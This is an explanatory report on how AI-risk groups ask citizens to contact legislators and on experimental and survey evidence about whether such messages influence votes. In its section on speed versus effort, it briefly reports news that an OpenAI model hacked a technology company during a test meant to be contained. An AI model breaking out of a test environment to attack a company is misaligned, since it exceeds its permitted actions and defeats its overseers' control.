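# Writing to legislators about AI risk: what campaigns ask of citizens and whether it influences policy

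## What AI risk campaigns ask people to send

Several campaign groups encourage people to contact their legislators about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They publish model letters, telephone scripts and contact tools, which are web pages that find a person's legislators and draft or send them a message. Two of the best known groups are PauseAI, an international volunteer movement with national branches, and ControlAI, a non-profit organisation whose staff also meet legislators in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. The groups believe that enough messages will move legislators towards regulating AI. Their effect depends a good deal on what a legislator's office does with an email, which the groups' own guidance describes in more than one way.

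PauseAI wants a treaty. *One year of PauseAI UK*, written by the organisers of its British branch, describes a global pause on AI development under an international AI Safety Agency, which would determine when developers could safely build more powerful systems. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities across nearly all tasks. This is narrower than a pause because it would leave specialised systems alone. ControlAI makes a milder request of British parliamentarians, asking them to publicly support its *Campaign Statement*, a short text that warns of superintelligence and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

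### Why the campaigns turn to citizens

Both groups start from the belief that legislators hear little about the subject. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* argues that most politicians don't know that AI poses an extinction risk, and that every call, email or letter changes that. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, one of the group's policy advisers, estimated that 80–85% of the British parliamentarians in those meetings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. A member of the House of Commons (MP) typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with local casework, so hardly anyone in the office has time to read up on AI.

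Those are a campaigner's impressions from late 2024 to May 2025. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had signed a letter by September 2026 asking the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence. They are still a small fraction of the two houses, but campaigns now have less reason to assume that UK lawmakers know little about AI risk.

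PauseAI also argues that an email will stand out because few people write. Its *US Lobbying Guide* says that members of Congress want to keep their seats, so they need to know what their constituents (the people who live in the area they represent) think, and most constituents never call or write. This argument becomes somewhat weaker as campaigns persuade more people to write, and ControlAI alone counts more than 195,000 messages sent with its help.

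PauseAI and ControlAI both use the phrase "common knowledge". A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and also knows that everyone else knows it. The idea seems to be that legislators who privately worry about AI may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish until they can see that colleagues and voters worry too. It's not obvious that emails achieve this. PauseAI recommends email partly because it is private, so a politician who hasn't yet formed a view can answer without social pressure. But a private email reaches only one office and doesn't show the recipient what other legislators think. ControlAI's approach fits the theory better because it asks MPs for permission to publish their names and faces as supporters of the campaign statement.

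### PauseAI's email builder

PauseAI's *Email Builder* is a web page that drafts an email for the user to edit and send. The user first chooses a recipient. PauseAI suggests a minister who might attend the next international AI summit, a politician who has taken up new digital or scientific topics before, or someone who represents the user, perhaps from the party the user voted for. The user may well live outside the recipient's constituency. PauseAI's *Tips for effective lobbying* explains that the group wants to find a political "champion" in every country, which is a different aim from showing a legislator that local voters care. It advises supporters to study that person's ambitions, background and trusted peers.

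Next the user picks a concern from a menu. PauseAI advises matching it to the recipient, so that a politician who has worked on cybersecurity gets an email about cybersecurity. The user then picks a request, such as preparing for a summit, organising a debate or holding a meeting. The page assembles a text with placeholders for the recipient's name, the country, the sender's name, and something the recipient has done that deserves thanks, which takes a little research to fill in.

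The last step is to personalise the message, which PauseAI recommends but doesn't require. It suggests reading up on the recipient, explaining why you care and why you took the time to write, and adding recent policy news, preferably local. The same tool can therefore produce two kinds of message. Senders who skip this step send a form message, which is written by a campaign and carries little more of their own than a name and address. Senders who follow the suggestions send a personalised message, which they wrote or substantially changed, giving their own reasons or circumstances.

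The default text runs to more than 500 words. It opens with expert opinion, stating that half of AI researchers put the chance that superintelligence will end humanity at 10% or more, that AI safety scientists put it at 30% on average, and that the prize-winning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have warned of the danger. The sender then argues that nobody knows how to align AI with human goals and values, so a superintelligent system might pursue a goal of its own without people being able to stop it, and that even a controllable system would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. The text adds that AI has progressed faster than forecast and may soon build better AI. It says companies won't stop for fear of losing ground to competitors, and countries face the same incentive, so the sender asks the recipient to work towards international treaty negotiations on "compute governance"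 (control over the chips and data centres needed to train AI), with some mechanism that can pause dangerous training runs.

PauseAI warns users that the template is "not always up-to-date", and parts of it have aged. Its example of fast progress, an AI passing university entrance exams, dates from March 2023. The builder still refers to the next "AI Safety Summit", though the hosts had dropped "Safety" from the name by the 2025 Paris meeting. The claim near the end that some country should take the lead and "not a single one is doing so" is the most likely to irritate a well-informed MP, who will notice that the email's author hasn't kept up with the news. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 legislators in Britain and the United States put forward bills to ban superintelligence. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since warned that AI could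 develop faster than humans can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026). Neither the bills nor the warning amounts to the treaty negotiations PauseAI wants, and Burnham's government opposes the British bill.

The survey figures are current but open to dispute. They come from researchers who chose to reply, and answers to such questions change with the wording. A sceptical reader can also point out that if half of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, the other half put it lower. The figures can still be useful, but a sender who quotes them should be ready for these objections.

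### ControlAI's tools

ControlAI asks much less of the sender. British users of its *Write to your MP* enter a postcode, and the tool generates an email asking their MP to sign the campaign statement. This "takes less than a minute", according to ControlAI's *Take Action*. Users of *Mail your MP* also enter a postcode, but ControlAI prints and posts the letter. Americans can have the group send a message to their senators.

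People elsewhere get a text to copy, ControlAI's *Write to your representative*. It is about half the length of PauseAI's and relies almost entirely on authority. The sender says that AI company leaders and top experts are warning of extinction, quotes their 2023 statement, and expresses concern that several of the largest companies still aim to build superintelligence. The text cites no survey percentages and barely explains how extinction would happen. García Martínez gives a reason for arguing this way in meetings: an advocate who simply asserts that AI could cause extinction has to prove it, whereas a list of signatories that includes Nobel laureates and the companies' own chief executives gets the listener's attention before the advocate starts explaining.

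The requests differ too. Very few legislators can open treaty negotiations, which may be why PauseAI points its users towards ministers. Any legislator can meet the first request in ControlAI's template, to call publicly for new laws on superintelligence. A later request, for a coalition aimed at banning it, is harder to meet. ControlAI's template also has a space for the sender's constituency, but PauseAI's default text doesn't, so a recipient can't tell from that text whether the writer is a local voter.

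Since September 2026, campaigners have been able to name specific bills. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the American bill "faces long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. It has still drawn in groups from outside AI safety.

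One of them, the environmental organisation Food & Water Watch, wrote a complete message to Congress with slots for the sender's name and address. Its page, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says in the introduction that the sponsors have introduced the bill, but the message calls it a bill "to be introduced soon" and misspells the AI company Anthropic twice. Anyone who sends the message without reading it repeats these mistakes. Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* is even faster to send. It is an open letter to the Senate that people sign by texting a code to a phone number.

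### Speed or effort

An appeal to Americans at the end of July 2026 argued most openly for sending a message quickly. It went out the day after more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published a letter urging the federal government to prepare to slow AI development, and about a week after news that an OpenAI model had hacked a technology company during a test that was meant to be contained. The appeal argued that industry insiders, the public and their own reaction to the news would all push legislators in the same direction at once. It supplied three paragraphs, any or all of which readers could copy, and told them not to worry about whether to ask for a halt now, the capacity to halt later or an end to the race between companies. No bill was under consideration, so a staff member would probably glance at the message and add one to a tally of people who want AI regulated.

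If offices do work that way, each message only adds to a count, extra care over its wording is wasted, and a campaign should make sending as quick as it can. (The point about policy detail has weakened since, because a staff member can now record support for a particular bill.) PauseAI sometimes takes a similar view. Its *Take action* calls emails "completely overpowered", a gaming term for something far more effective than it should be, and tells supporters to be less exacting in their work.

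Yet PauseAI also asks people to research the recipient and tell a personal story, which makes sense only if someone reads the message and responds to its content. Other groups combine ready-made messages with requests or promises of personalization. In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union supplied a message opposing a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but ACLU's *Congress* also asked senders to "make the message your own where possible". The Center for AI Safety, in CAIS's *Take Action on AI*, promises a "personalized message" from a two-step process, though so short a process leaves little room for personalization. *Make your voice heard on AI Safety*, a tool for contacting German and European representatives, directs people with three minutes to ControlAI and suggests that those with longer prepare a phone call by working out which risk they want to raise, why it matters to them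 personally and what they want the representative to do.

The two approaches are compatible if the quick message is used to get a meeting, because the constituent then makes the effort in person. PauseAI UK built a tool that lets people email their MP in 60 seconds to ask for a meeting about making AI companies legally liable for severe harms. In *Possible mistake EAs are making* ("EAs" are effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money), a user who had never written to an MP before describes the result. Three constituents from Oxford expected ten minutes with their MP and got 45. The disagreement remains for messages that don't lead to a meeting, though legislative staff mostly tell researchers that personal effort counts for more.

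### The advice most guides share

Much of the other advice is the same across campaigns. They tell people to write to their own representative and say where they live, though there are exceptions. During the 2025 fight over state AI laws, *Americans, call your senators* told people to contact members of the Senate Budget Committee, even those from other states, because, it said, the committee was handling the bill. Campaigns also advise making one clear request, ideally about a named bill. In the sample from PauseAI's American guide, constituents ask the legislator's staff whether they can count on the member to co-sponsor or support the bill. Where no bill exists, the guide still recommends asking for something specific. Campaigns also ask people to say why they care, be polite, and thank the legislator for anything useful they have already done.

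After a meeting, PauseAI advises people to send a thank-you email straight away, send a reminder of the request two weeks later and perhaps ask for another meeting after four weeks or more. García Martínez followed up "relentlessly" with parliamentarians who hadn't replied and found that nobody got angry and some were grateful, provided that the reminders were kind and contained no scolding about slow replies. A meeting is worth asking for even though, in Congress, it will probably be with staff. PauseAI's guide tells people to allow four to six weeks to arrange one and to expect it to last about half an hour. PauseAI UK's organisers would like 20 volunteers in every constituency to email their MP and all turn up to the meeting, but they count only about 100 people in the whole country who fairly reliably take part when prompted.

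An invented example shows what personalising involves. A form paragraph might read:

> I am very worried about superintelligent AI. Nobel Prize winners and the heads of AI companies have warned that it could wipe out humanity. Please support new laws to protect the public.

A teacher might turn it into this:

> I teach computing at a secondary school in Hexham. Last term a sixth-former asked me whether people would still be able to switch AI systems off by the time she was my age. I couldn't reassure her, because some of the people who build them say they aren't sure either. Would you publicly support Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Bill? I'd be glad to talk about it at one of your constituency surgeries.

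Unlike the form paragraph, the teacher's could only have come from her, and the MP's office can see at once that she is local. She cuts the expert warning to half a sentence, which loses little because an office that has received any of the campaigns' templates has already read it. She also replaces "new laws" with a bill that the MP can support or decline to support. An American would instead name the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with the number H.R. 10538 for a representative or S. 5493 for a senator. Both numbers appear in Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a petition for the bill. The rewriting takes perhaps ten minutes, and the story has to be true, because a legislator who agrees to meet may well ask about it.

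## Experiments on whether contact changes legislators' votes

Watching how MPs act after they receive emails like the teacher's wouldn't show whether the emails work, because people write most when an issue is already getting attention. The American appeal of July 2026 went out just after the AI employees' letter and the news that an OpenAI model had hacked a company. If senators had publicly backed regulation a week later, the mail would have looked effective even if they had all reacted only to the news.

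Geography causes a similar problem. A district where many people worry about AI will probably send more mail, and will also tend to elect someone who shares that worry. Matsusaka (2025) compared state legislators' votes on laws with their constituents' votes in referendums on the same laws. Legislators seemed to match their constituents mainly because voters choose like-minded people, and there was little support for theories that emphasize the wish to be re-elected. This casts some doubt on PauseAI's argument that members of Congress will listen because they want to keep their seats. Campaigns also choose their targets, and *Exploiting Information Power*, a textbook chapter on lobbying, points out that activists will look more effective than they are if they target easily swayed legislators, and less effective than they are if they target the hardest cases.

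In a field experiment, researchers avoid these problems by randomly choosing which legislators will hear from constituents during a real campaign, then comparing their votes with those of the other legislators. News, party and local opinion should affect both groups about equally, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the contact.

### Emails in New Hampshire, calls in Michigan

Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. The coalition's software sent supporters' emails to a random group of state legislators but not to a control group. Each legislator in the first group got only about three emails. Bergan (2023), in *Ask the expert*, estimates that the emails raised support by 20 percentage points on the two critical votes but had no effect on procedural votes.

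A 20-point effect from three emails is suspiciously large. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, a review for education campaigners, gives the sample as 120 legislators, which must be a subset because New Hampshire has 424. Magee calls the effect significant, but if half of the 120 got emails and the votes split about evenly, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. On those assumptions, a true effect of 5 points would fit the result about as well as one of 35. An experiment this small can only produce a significant result when the estimate is very large, so the true effect is probably smaller than 20 points. Some effect is still easy to believe, because the state's lower house has one member for roughly every 3,500 people, and three emails may be more than many members get about most bills.

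*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2014) tested whether phone calls from constituents affected legislators' votes on a Michigan bill that would have required every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm working for a health charity called voters, read them a short description of the bill and asked if they would urge their legislator to vote for it. The firm immediately connected those who agreed to the legislator's office, free of charge. Legislators in the three treatment groups were due to get 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks, and those in the control group none. On final passage, legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill than those in the control group.

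According to Magee, the sample was 148 legislators, the whole Michigan legislature. If four in five voted yes, a simple comparison of two equal halves would have a margin of error of about 13 points, roughly the size of the effect. Bergan and Cole grouped legislators by party, chamber and past behaviour before randomising, which should narrow that margin. They also tested whether some groups of legislators responded more strongly than others. The one promising difference, between Republicans and Democrats, was no longer significant after they corrected for making ten comparisons.

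Legislators assigned 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those assigned 22. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely, except on a few prominent issues, that a handful of calls is enough. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from extra calls because each group had so few legislators, but it gives campaigns no reason to expect that tripling the number of calls will triple the effect. Neither experiment tested a single message. The smallest number tested was about three emails in New Hampshire and 22 calls in Michigan, so the effect of one person's message is unknown.

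The Michigan result also bears on whether campaigns should make contact quick or ask citizens for more effort. *Exploiting Information Power* explains grassroots lobbying through signalling theory. Legislators can't see how much voters care, so they look for behaviour that only people who care would bother with. A message should therefore have less influence when the campaign does nearly all the work. Yet the Michigan calls had an effect even though a stranger rang the callers, told them what to ask for and put them through. Perhaps the legislators' offices didn't know this, or perhaps even weak evidence of interest is enough on an obscure bill. The experiment offers some support for making contact quick, but it didn't compare scripted calls with personal ones, which might have done better still.

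### Information or pressure

Constituents' messages might change votes because legislators fear angry voters, or because they hadn't known what their constituents thought. Butler and Nickerson (2011) isolated the second possibility in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?* They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008, then gave a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were "much more likely" to vote in line with constituent opinion. No voter had contacted them as part of the experiment, so information alone seems to have changed their votes.

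The size of that effect is harder to estimate because legislators talk to each other. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, noted that the original analysis didn't allow for this. If legislators who had the figures passed them on, some of the control group may have seen them too. The same objection applies to New Hampshire and Michigan, where legislators might have told colleagues about the calls. *Encouraging politicians to act on climate*, a field experiment with local officials in six Western countries, gives some support to the basic finding. Information about constituency opinion on climate made the officials more responsive to public preferences.

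An AI campaign's emails come only from its supporters, while a survey also includes people who disagree. A legislator who knows this should treat the emails as poor evidence of what the district thinks. A campaign confident of local support might do better to pay for a poll in one constituency and send the MP the result.

Legislators also discount people they disagree with. Bergan and two colleagues showed elected local policymakers across the United States an invented email for or against a higher minimum wage. Policymakers who disagreed with the writer gave lower ratings on everything they were asked about, including the writer's sincerity and understanding of the issue, and were more likely to think the email was a form letter. Summarising and citing a study improved ratings of the writer's understanding more than claiming to have "read a lot about" the issue did. The experiment measured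 impressions of a hypothetical constituent, not votes, but it suggests that the teacher in Hexham should add one good source to her story, particularly if her MP is sceptical.

Chatbots can produce a fluent letter with a personal touch in seconds, so good prose is now weaker evidence of the sender's effort. A true local detail that the legislator's office can check is probably better evidence.

### Getting supporters to write

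Letter-writing campaigns can only change votes if supporters act on the request to write. In July 2019 People's Vote, the main British group campaigning for a second referendum on Brexit, tested whether an email could get them to do so. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, analyses the results. The campaign emailed a link to its "Write to your MP" tool to a random four-fifths of 119,362 supporters whose MPs hadn't backed a second referendum. The control group received nothing but could still find the tool on the campaign's website. Within three days, 3.4% of those emailed had used the tool to write to their MP, compared with 0.1% of the control group.

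That came to about 3,344 extra emails to 346 MPs, or between nine and ten each. Some of the writers might otherwise have contacted their MP another way, but traffic on WriteToThem, a popular British site for contacting politicians, didn't change noticeably. The samples were large enough that chance isn't a serious concern. One of the researchers worked for People's Vote at the time, though the team had registered its hypotheses in advance. The experiment didn't track whether any MP changed position.

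Sending a single email to a list costs almost nothing, and it gave each MP about three times as many messages as the New Hampshire legislators had received. But it took about 29 supporters to produce one extra message, and they had already signed up during the most heated British political dispute in decades. An AI group with 50 subscribers in a constituency should expect one or two extra emails from a similar appeal.

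Wording made less difference than the campaign had hoped. Stressing urgency didn't help, and telling supporters that their MP disagreed with them didn't help on average. Previous donors did respond to learning that their MP disagreed, but Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis. Personal appeals may do better. Magee describes an experiment by Hahrie Han with 3,750 members of a healthcare group, in which 3.7% signed a pledge after a standard email and 11% after one that quoted their own earlier survey answers.

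Telling people how a problem threatens them can make them less likely to sign a petition, which should concern groups that warn of extinction. Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed about 100,000 people on an environmental group's list. Adding a paragraph on how climate change threatened recipients' health or food made them more favourable to the cause, but it cut petition signatures by 13% for health and 15% for food. Levine and Kline think the threat made people feel short of time and money. Warnings of extinction may not have the same effect, because people can't prepare for it by saving money, but AI campaigns could easily test this by varying their own emails.

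### Experiments that found little or nothing

The closest match to ControlAI's request for public support comes from Canada. In *Can citizen pressure influence politicians' communication about climate change?*, constituents asked 335 members of the national parliament to post a short, ready-made climate message on Twitter. Only one MP posted it, as one of the researchers wrote in The Conversation, though there was some evidence that the number of emails an MP received made a difference. Like signing ControlAI's campaign statement, posting the message was a public gesture that wasn't tied to a bill. ControlAI has had far more success, but its staff also brief MPs in person, so that success can't be attributed to the emails alone.

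Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments with lobbyists in two American state legislatures and found no significant effect in any of them. In one, a disabled veteran volunteering as an advocate met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and briefed them on bills to help veterans. They were no more likely to co-sponsor the bills afterwards. The estimated effect was a fall of 1.2 percentage points (standard error 2.1), which makes a gain of more than about 3 points unlikely. Legislators who got the same briefing from a member of the legislature's staff appeared much more supportive, and Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. The evidence for this is thin, because the staff member had by chance drawn two especially popular bills. After adjusting for that, the effect was 4 points (standard error 3.1), too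 uncertain to distinguish from zero.

In the other three experiments, higher education lobbyists emailed legislators about funding and asked them to tweet their support, but hardly any did. In two of these experiments the control group got the same request, so the comparison tested only whether adding a one-page research summary made a difference.

These results needn't contradict Bergan's, because the lobbyists offered expertise, while Bergan's callers and writers showed that somebody in the district cared. A 2020 experiment by Yan, which Camp and colleagues describe, supports that distinction. A call from an interest group's staff didn't make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. Yan's experiment is the closest thing to a replication of the Michigan study, and nobody appears to have repeated either of Bergan's experiments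 in a national legislature.

### Would it work for AI risk?

No comparable experiment has tested messages about AI risk. Constituency size is less of an obstacle in Britain than in the US Congress. A British MP represents a little over 100,000 people, close to the figure of about 90,000 for a member of Michigan's lower house. A member of the US House of Representatives has around 760,000, so a few dozen calls there will count for much less. Americans also face more competition for a meeting. Magee reports an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman in which a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when the request described the visitors as local donors rather than local constituents.

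Party discipline probably matters more in Britain than it did in New Hampshire and Michigan, where legislators could vote against their party on smoking or bullying without much consequence. Members of a national parliament often can't do that. When Canadian MPs voted on the Trans Mountain oil pipeline in 2017, only 2 of the 301 who took part went against their party, according to *When do politicians pursue more policy information?*. British MPs rebel more often, but Burnham's government opposes the superintelligence bill, so a Labour MP who voted for it would be defying the leadership. An email might more easily persuade that MP to ask a question or sign a statement than to vote for the bill.

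Bergan expects smaller effects on well-publicised and polarising issues, and some evidence from Congress supports this. *Does the U.S. Congress Respond to Public Opinion on Trade?*, by Lee, Pomirchy and Schonfeld, tracked members' positions before the 1993 vote on the North American Free Trade Agreement and found no evidence that members followed shifts in their constituents' opinions. The study wasn't randomised and concerned opinion rather than mail, but it gives reason to doubt that legislators will move on a major national question just because voters do. AI is becoming such a question. Supporting a ban on superintelligence would also put a legislator at odds with some of the world's richest companies, whereas an anti-bullying policy has few determined opponents.

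Messages about AI are therefore likely to work best when sent to American state legislators shortly before a vote on a little-known bill. The findings apply least to requests that Congress or Parliament ban superintelligence at some unspecified time.

Campaigns could test their own emails instead of extrapolating from experiments on smoking and bullying. ControlAI's tools already sort senders by postcode, so the group could promote them for one month in a random half of the constituencies whose MPs haven't signed its statement, then count new signatures in both halves. It would learn more about its own emails this way than it can from all of those experiments.

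## What legislative staff say they do with messages

Bergan's experiments tested whether messages to legislators affected their votes, but couldn't show what legislators' offices did with the messages. Legislative staff can describe some of that process. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the US Congress, where a message usually passes through a junior aide, a database and a summary before it reaches anyone who advises on policy.

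### The route through a congressional office

A member of the House of Representatives can employ up to 18 full-time staff. *How congressional offices process constituent communication*, a guide for advocates, estimates that more than a third of an office's staff work on constituents' messages about issues. Much of this work falls to the legislative correspondent, a junior aide who has to answer mail on every subject Congress deals with. *Legislative Correspondence Management Practices*, a doctoral dissertation (Abernathy, 2015), surveyed 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014. The offices' most common estimate was 1,000 contacts in an average week, and about a third said a busy week could bring more than 2,500. Even if few people write about AI, staff have to handle an email about it alongside many messages on other subjects.

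An aide first checks that the sender lives in the district, normally from a postal address. PauseAI's default text has no place for an address, so an office may screen out messages from people who don't add one.

The aide then tags the message by issue. In *Managing constituent correspondence*, a summary of the same survey, Abernathy reports that 89% of offices did this but only 65% noted which side the sender took. Nearly all offices logged every letter and email, because software automates most of the process. A fifth didn't log phone calls, and about nine in ten didn't log Facebook messages. Several offices logged a call only if the caller needed a reply, so callers who want their call logged can ask for a reply.

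Software also groups emails that share much of their text, so the aide can answer a whole batch with one letter. Some offices sort by internet address too, because messages sent through a campaign's website all come from the same one. Users of PauseAI's email builder send the emails themselves, so the messages don't share an address, but they still share wording.

Most offices circulate a mail report, usually weekly. In Abernathy's survey, about half listed only the issues that drew the most mail, 17% listed no issues, and just nine offices said they gave the numbers for and against. So in many offices, an email asking for a ban on superintelligence is simply counted toward a total for "AI", which senior staff see only if enough other people wrote about AI in the same period. This gives campaigns a good reason to concentrate their messages in a single week.

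The sender eventually gets a letter explaining the member's position. The letter shows that the office logged the message, but not that anyone considered it. On a new subject like superintelligence, someone has to write a new letter, and this may be the first time the office works out its position.

LegBranch's *Are some constituent communications more likely to receive high-level attention?* notes that offices sort their mail so that the most important items reach senior staff or even the member. Aides have told researchers that they set aside moving personal stories for the member to read and answer. They don't say how many, but the share must be tiny in an office that gets 1,000 contacts a week.

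### A British MP's office

An MP's office is much smaller, and the person who opens an email about AI may also be helping a constituent with something like a housing repair, which will come first. By convention MPs act only for their own constituents, so their staff want the sender's address too. Labour and Conservative MPs can use shared research services that draft replies to common campaign emails, so a template sent to hundreds of MPs may get much the same answer from everyone in a party.

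A small office also helps the sender, because fewer people stand between the inbox and the MP. MPs also meet constituents at regular surgeries. An MP can forward a letter to the responsible minister, whose department then replies to the MP, so officials who work on AI policy may read a good letter.

### What staff say influences members

The most quoted evidence comes from the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit organisation that advises congressional offices and trains advocates. Its *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011) reports a survey of 260 staff in late 2010. Of these, 194 senior managers and staff who handle mail rated how much influence various kinds of contact might have if their member "has not already arrived at a firm decision on an issue". *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017) reports answers to the same question from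 about 190 staff in 2015.

| Kind of contact | "A lot" of influence, 2010 | "Some" or "a lot", 2010 | "Some" or "a lot", 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constituent's visit in person | 46% | 97% | 94% |
| Individualised postal letters | 20% | 90% | 88% |
| Individualised emails | 19% | 88% | 92% |
| Phone calls | 14% | 86% | 84% |
| Lobbyist's visit | 8% | 82% | 83% |
| Form emails | 1% | 51% | 56% |

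Advocates often quote the figures of around 90%, but most of those respondents chose "some" influence, which could mean very little. Staff may also have become less enthusiastic as email grew. In the foundation's 2004 survey, reported in *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*, 44% of staff thought individualised postal letters would have a lot of influence. In 2010, 20% did, though a different mix of respondents could explain part of the fall.

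The surveys are more useful on what to put in a message. In 2015, 91% of staff said it was helpful for constituents to explain how a bill would affect the district or state, but only 9% said messages frequently did so. For personal stories, the figures were 79% and 18%. In 2010, fewer than half of the mail staff called personal stories helpful, while about three-quarters wanted the sender's reasons or the local impact. Campaigns that ask people to share a story could also ask them to connect it to their district or state. This is hard for AI risk because extinction would affect every district equally. A constituent could write about a local data centre or a nearby hospital's use of AI, but this might draw attention away from extinction risk.

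### How far to trust the answers

Staff are probably reliable on how their office sorts its mail. They are less able to judge whether the mail changed a decision, because the decision also depended on the party, other members and interest groups. They also have good reason to tell a researcher that constituents matter, and those who answer surveys about constituent mail may care about it more than their colleagues do. Abernathy heard from 192 offices that wouldn't take part in any survey. The survey question is also limited to undecided members, so the answers don't show campaigners how many members are undecided, and it refers to emails in general without specifying how many arrive.

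Staff views of constituent mail also vary with seniority. Samantha McDonald, then a doctoral student who had worked with the Congressional Management Foundation, surveyed staff in 26 offices and reached a much gloomier conclusion. According to LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, offices use mail to monitor rough sentiment and send replies, and it "rarely influences policy". The junior staff who log it described much of it as misinformed, badly timed or unrelated to what the member was working on. The foundation's *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* praised the study but warned that it covered only junior staff, who seldom advise on policy.

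The 2015 survey went mainly to chiefs of staff, directors and legislative assistants, who mostly see the mail that junior colleagues have chosen to pass on. They could sincerely value constituents' emails even if most never reach them.

Campaigners also repeat a more specific claim, that fewer than 50 personalised messages are enough in about 70% of congressional offices, but accounts differ on what they are enough for. The summary of one evidence review, produced by a project on AI safety, says that 50 messages would get an undecided member to take the requested action. Later, the same review says they can prompt the office to consider taking it. The second version is much easier to believe, because considering a request might only mean that an aide looks up the bill. If 50 emails could decide what most undecided members did, two local clubs with opposite demands could each secure the same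 member's vote.

### How well staff know their constituents

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, tested how well senior aides knew their constituents' opinions. They surveyed 101 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and similar aides in August 2016, a response rate of 9.6%. More than 80% said that constituents' opinions or messages were very or extremely important to the advice they gave. But the aides were bad at guessing what share of their constituents supported five policies. For example, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Their guesses leaned towards their own opinions, and aides who relied more on business and conservative groups guessed worse.

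If aides misjudge opinion on AI in the same way, messages from constituents could correct them, though it is less certain that aides would believe the messages. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also asked the aides to imagine letters about a bill, and randomly varied who had sent them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of aides thought the letters at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. This fell to 34% for ordinary constituents and 29% for members of a non-profit citizens' group. More than a third called the group members' letters "not at all representative", compared with about 10% who said this of ordinary constituents' letters. The percentages are rough because each version went to only 17 to 36 aides, but a ControlAI supporter probably gains nothing by mentioning the group.

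The experiment also varied the number of letters and whether their wording was similar, and a later analysis reported those results on a four-point scale. Aides gave 20 letters 0.55 points more weight in their advice than two letters. Going from 20 to 200 letters added only 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. Similar wording reduced the weight by 0.46 points. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that 20 similarly worded letters would carry about as much weight as two that differ.

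The number of letters had more effect on whether aides would mention them to the member. Aides said they were 0.92 points more likely to mention 20 letters than two, and 0.49 points less likely to mention letters with similar wording. The sample was small and the letters were hypothetical, but the answers fit the Michigan result, where 65 calls were no more effective than 22.

### The argument over form messages

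Critics of form messages argue that a message that takes less than a minute to send is weak evidence that the sender cares. In 2015, 47% of aides agreed that most campaigns of identical messages go out without the constituent's knowledge or approval, a figure that had hardly changed in a decade. One chief of staff recalled replying to a constituent who then said they had never contacted the office, apparently because they had forgotten signing a form email. The House also has a separate electronic channel for advocacy campaigns. It is meant to make their mail easier to sort, but it may also make that mail easier to ignore.

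The AI safety review goes further and suggests that form emails might do net harm by using up staff time or making a cause look artificial. A House legislative assistant told Fitch and colleagues that generic emails drown out "those constituents who take the time to write in". But nobody seems to have shown that a form campaign lost its cause a vote.

Aides told Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues that the tally of messages for and against a bill often goes into their advice on how to vote, and that offices kept such tallies on the 2017 bill to repeal Obama's health-care law. But Abernathy found that only nine offices put the balance of opinion in their mail reports. Perhaps the others leave it out of the routine report and search the database when a vote approaches. If so, a form message about a named bill is worth more than one about AI in general, because the office can count it for or against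 that bill.

The Congressional Management Foundation's figures for 2010 to 2015 don't show form campaigns becoming less effective, although the foundation describes a "clear trend" in that direction. The share of staff who saw some influence in form emails went from 51% to 56% over that period. Many supporters who send a form message would otherwise send nothing. Campaigns lose the most when they give a ready-made text to people who would have written their own.

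The AI safety review also cites Abernathy's dissertation as a reason for doubt, because it tested several factors that might make correspondence more effective and found mostly null results. But those tests were about how offices handle mail, not what makes a message persuasive. Abernathy examined whether this handling helped explain how accurately members judged local opinion on a budget bill, the Keystone XL oil pipeline and gun control, how closely their positions matched that opinion, and how effective they were as legislators.

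The null results are weak evidence against the idea that mail teaches members much about their districts. If it did, members whose offices handled mail well should have known more. But people who write to Congress aren't typical of their district, so even a perfect record of the mail could mislead members, and a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 107 offices. The results don't contradict the foundation's finding that staff prefer personal emails to form emails, because Abernathy studied a different question.

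### When a chatbot does the personalising

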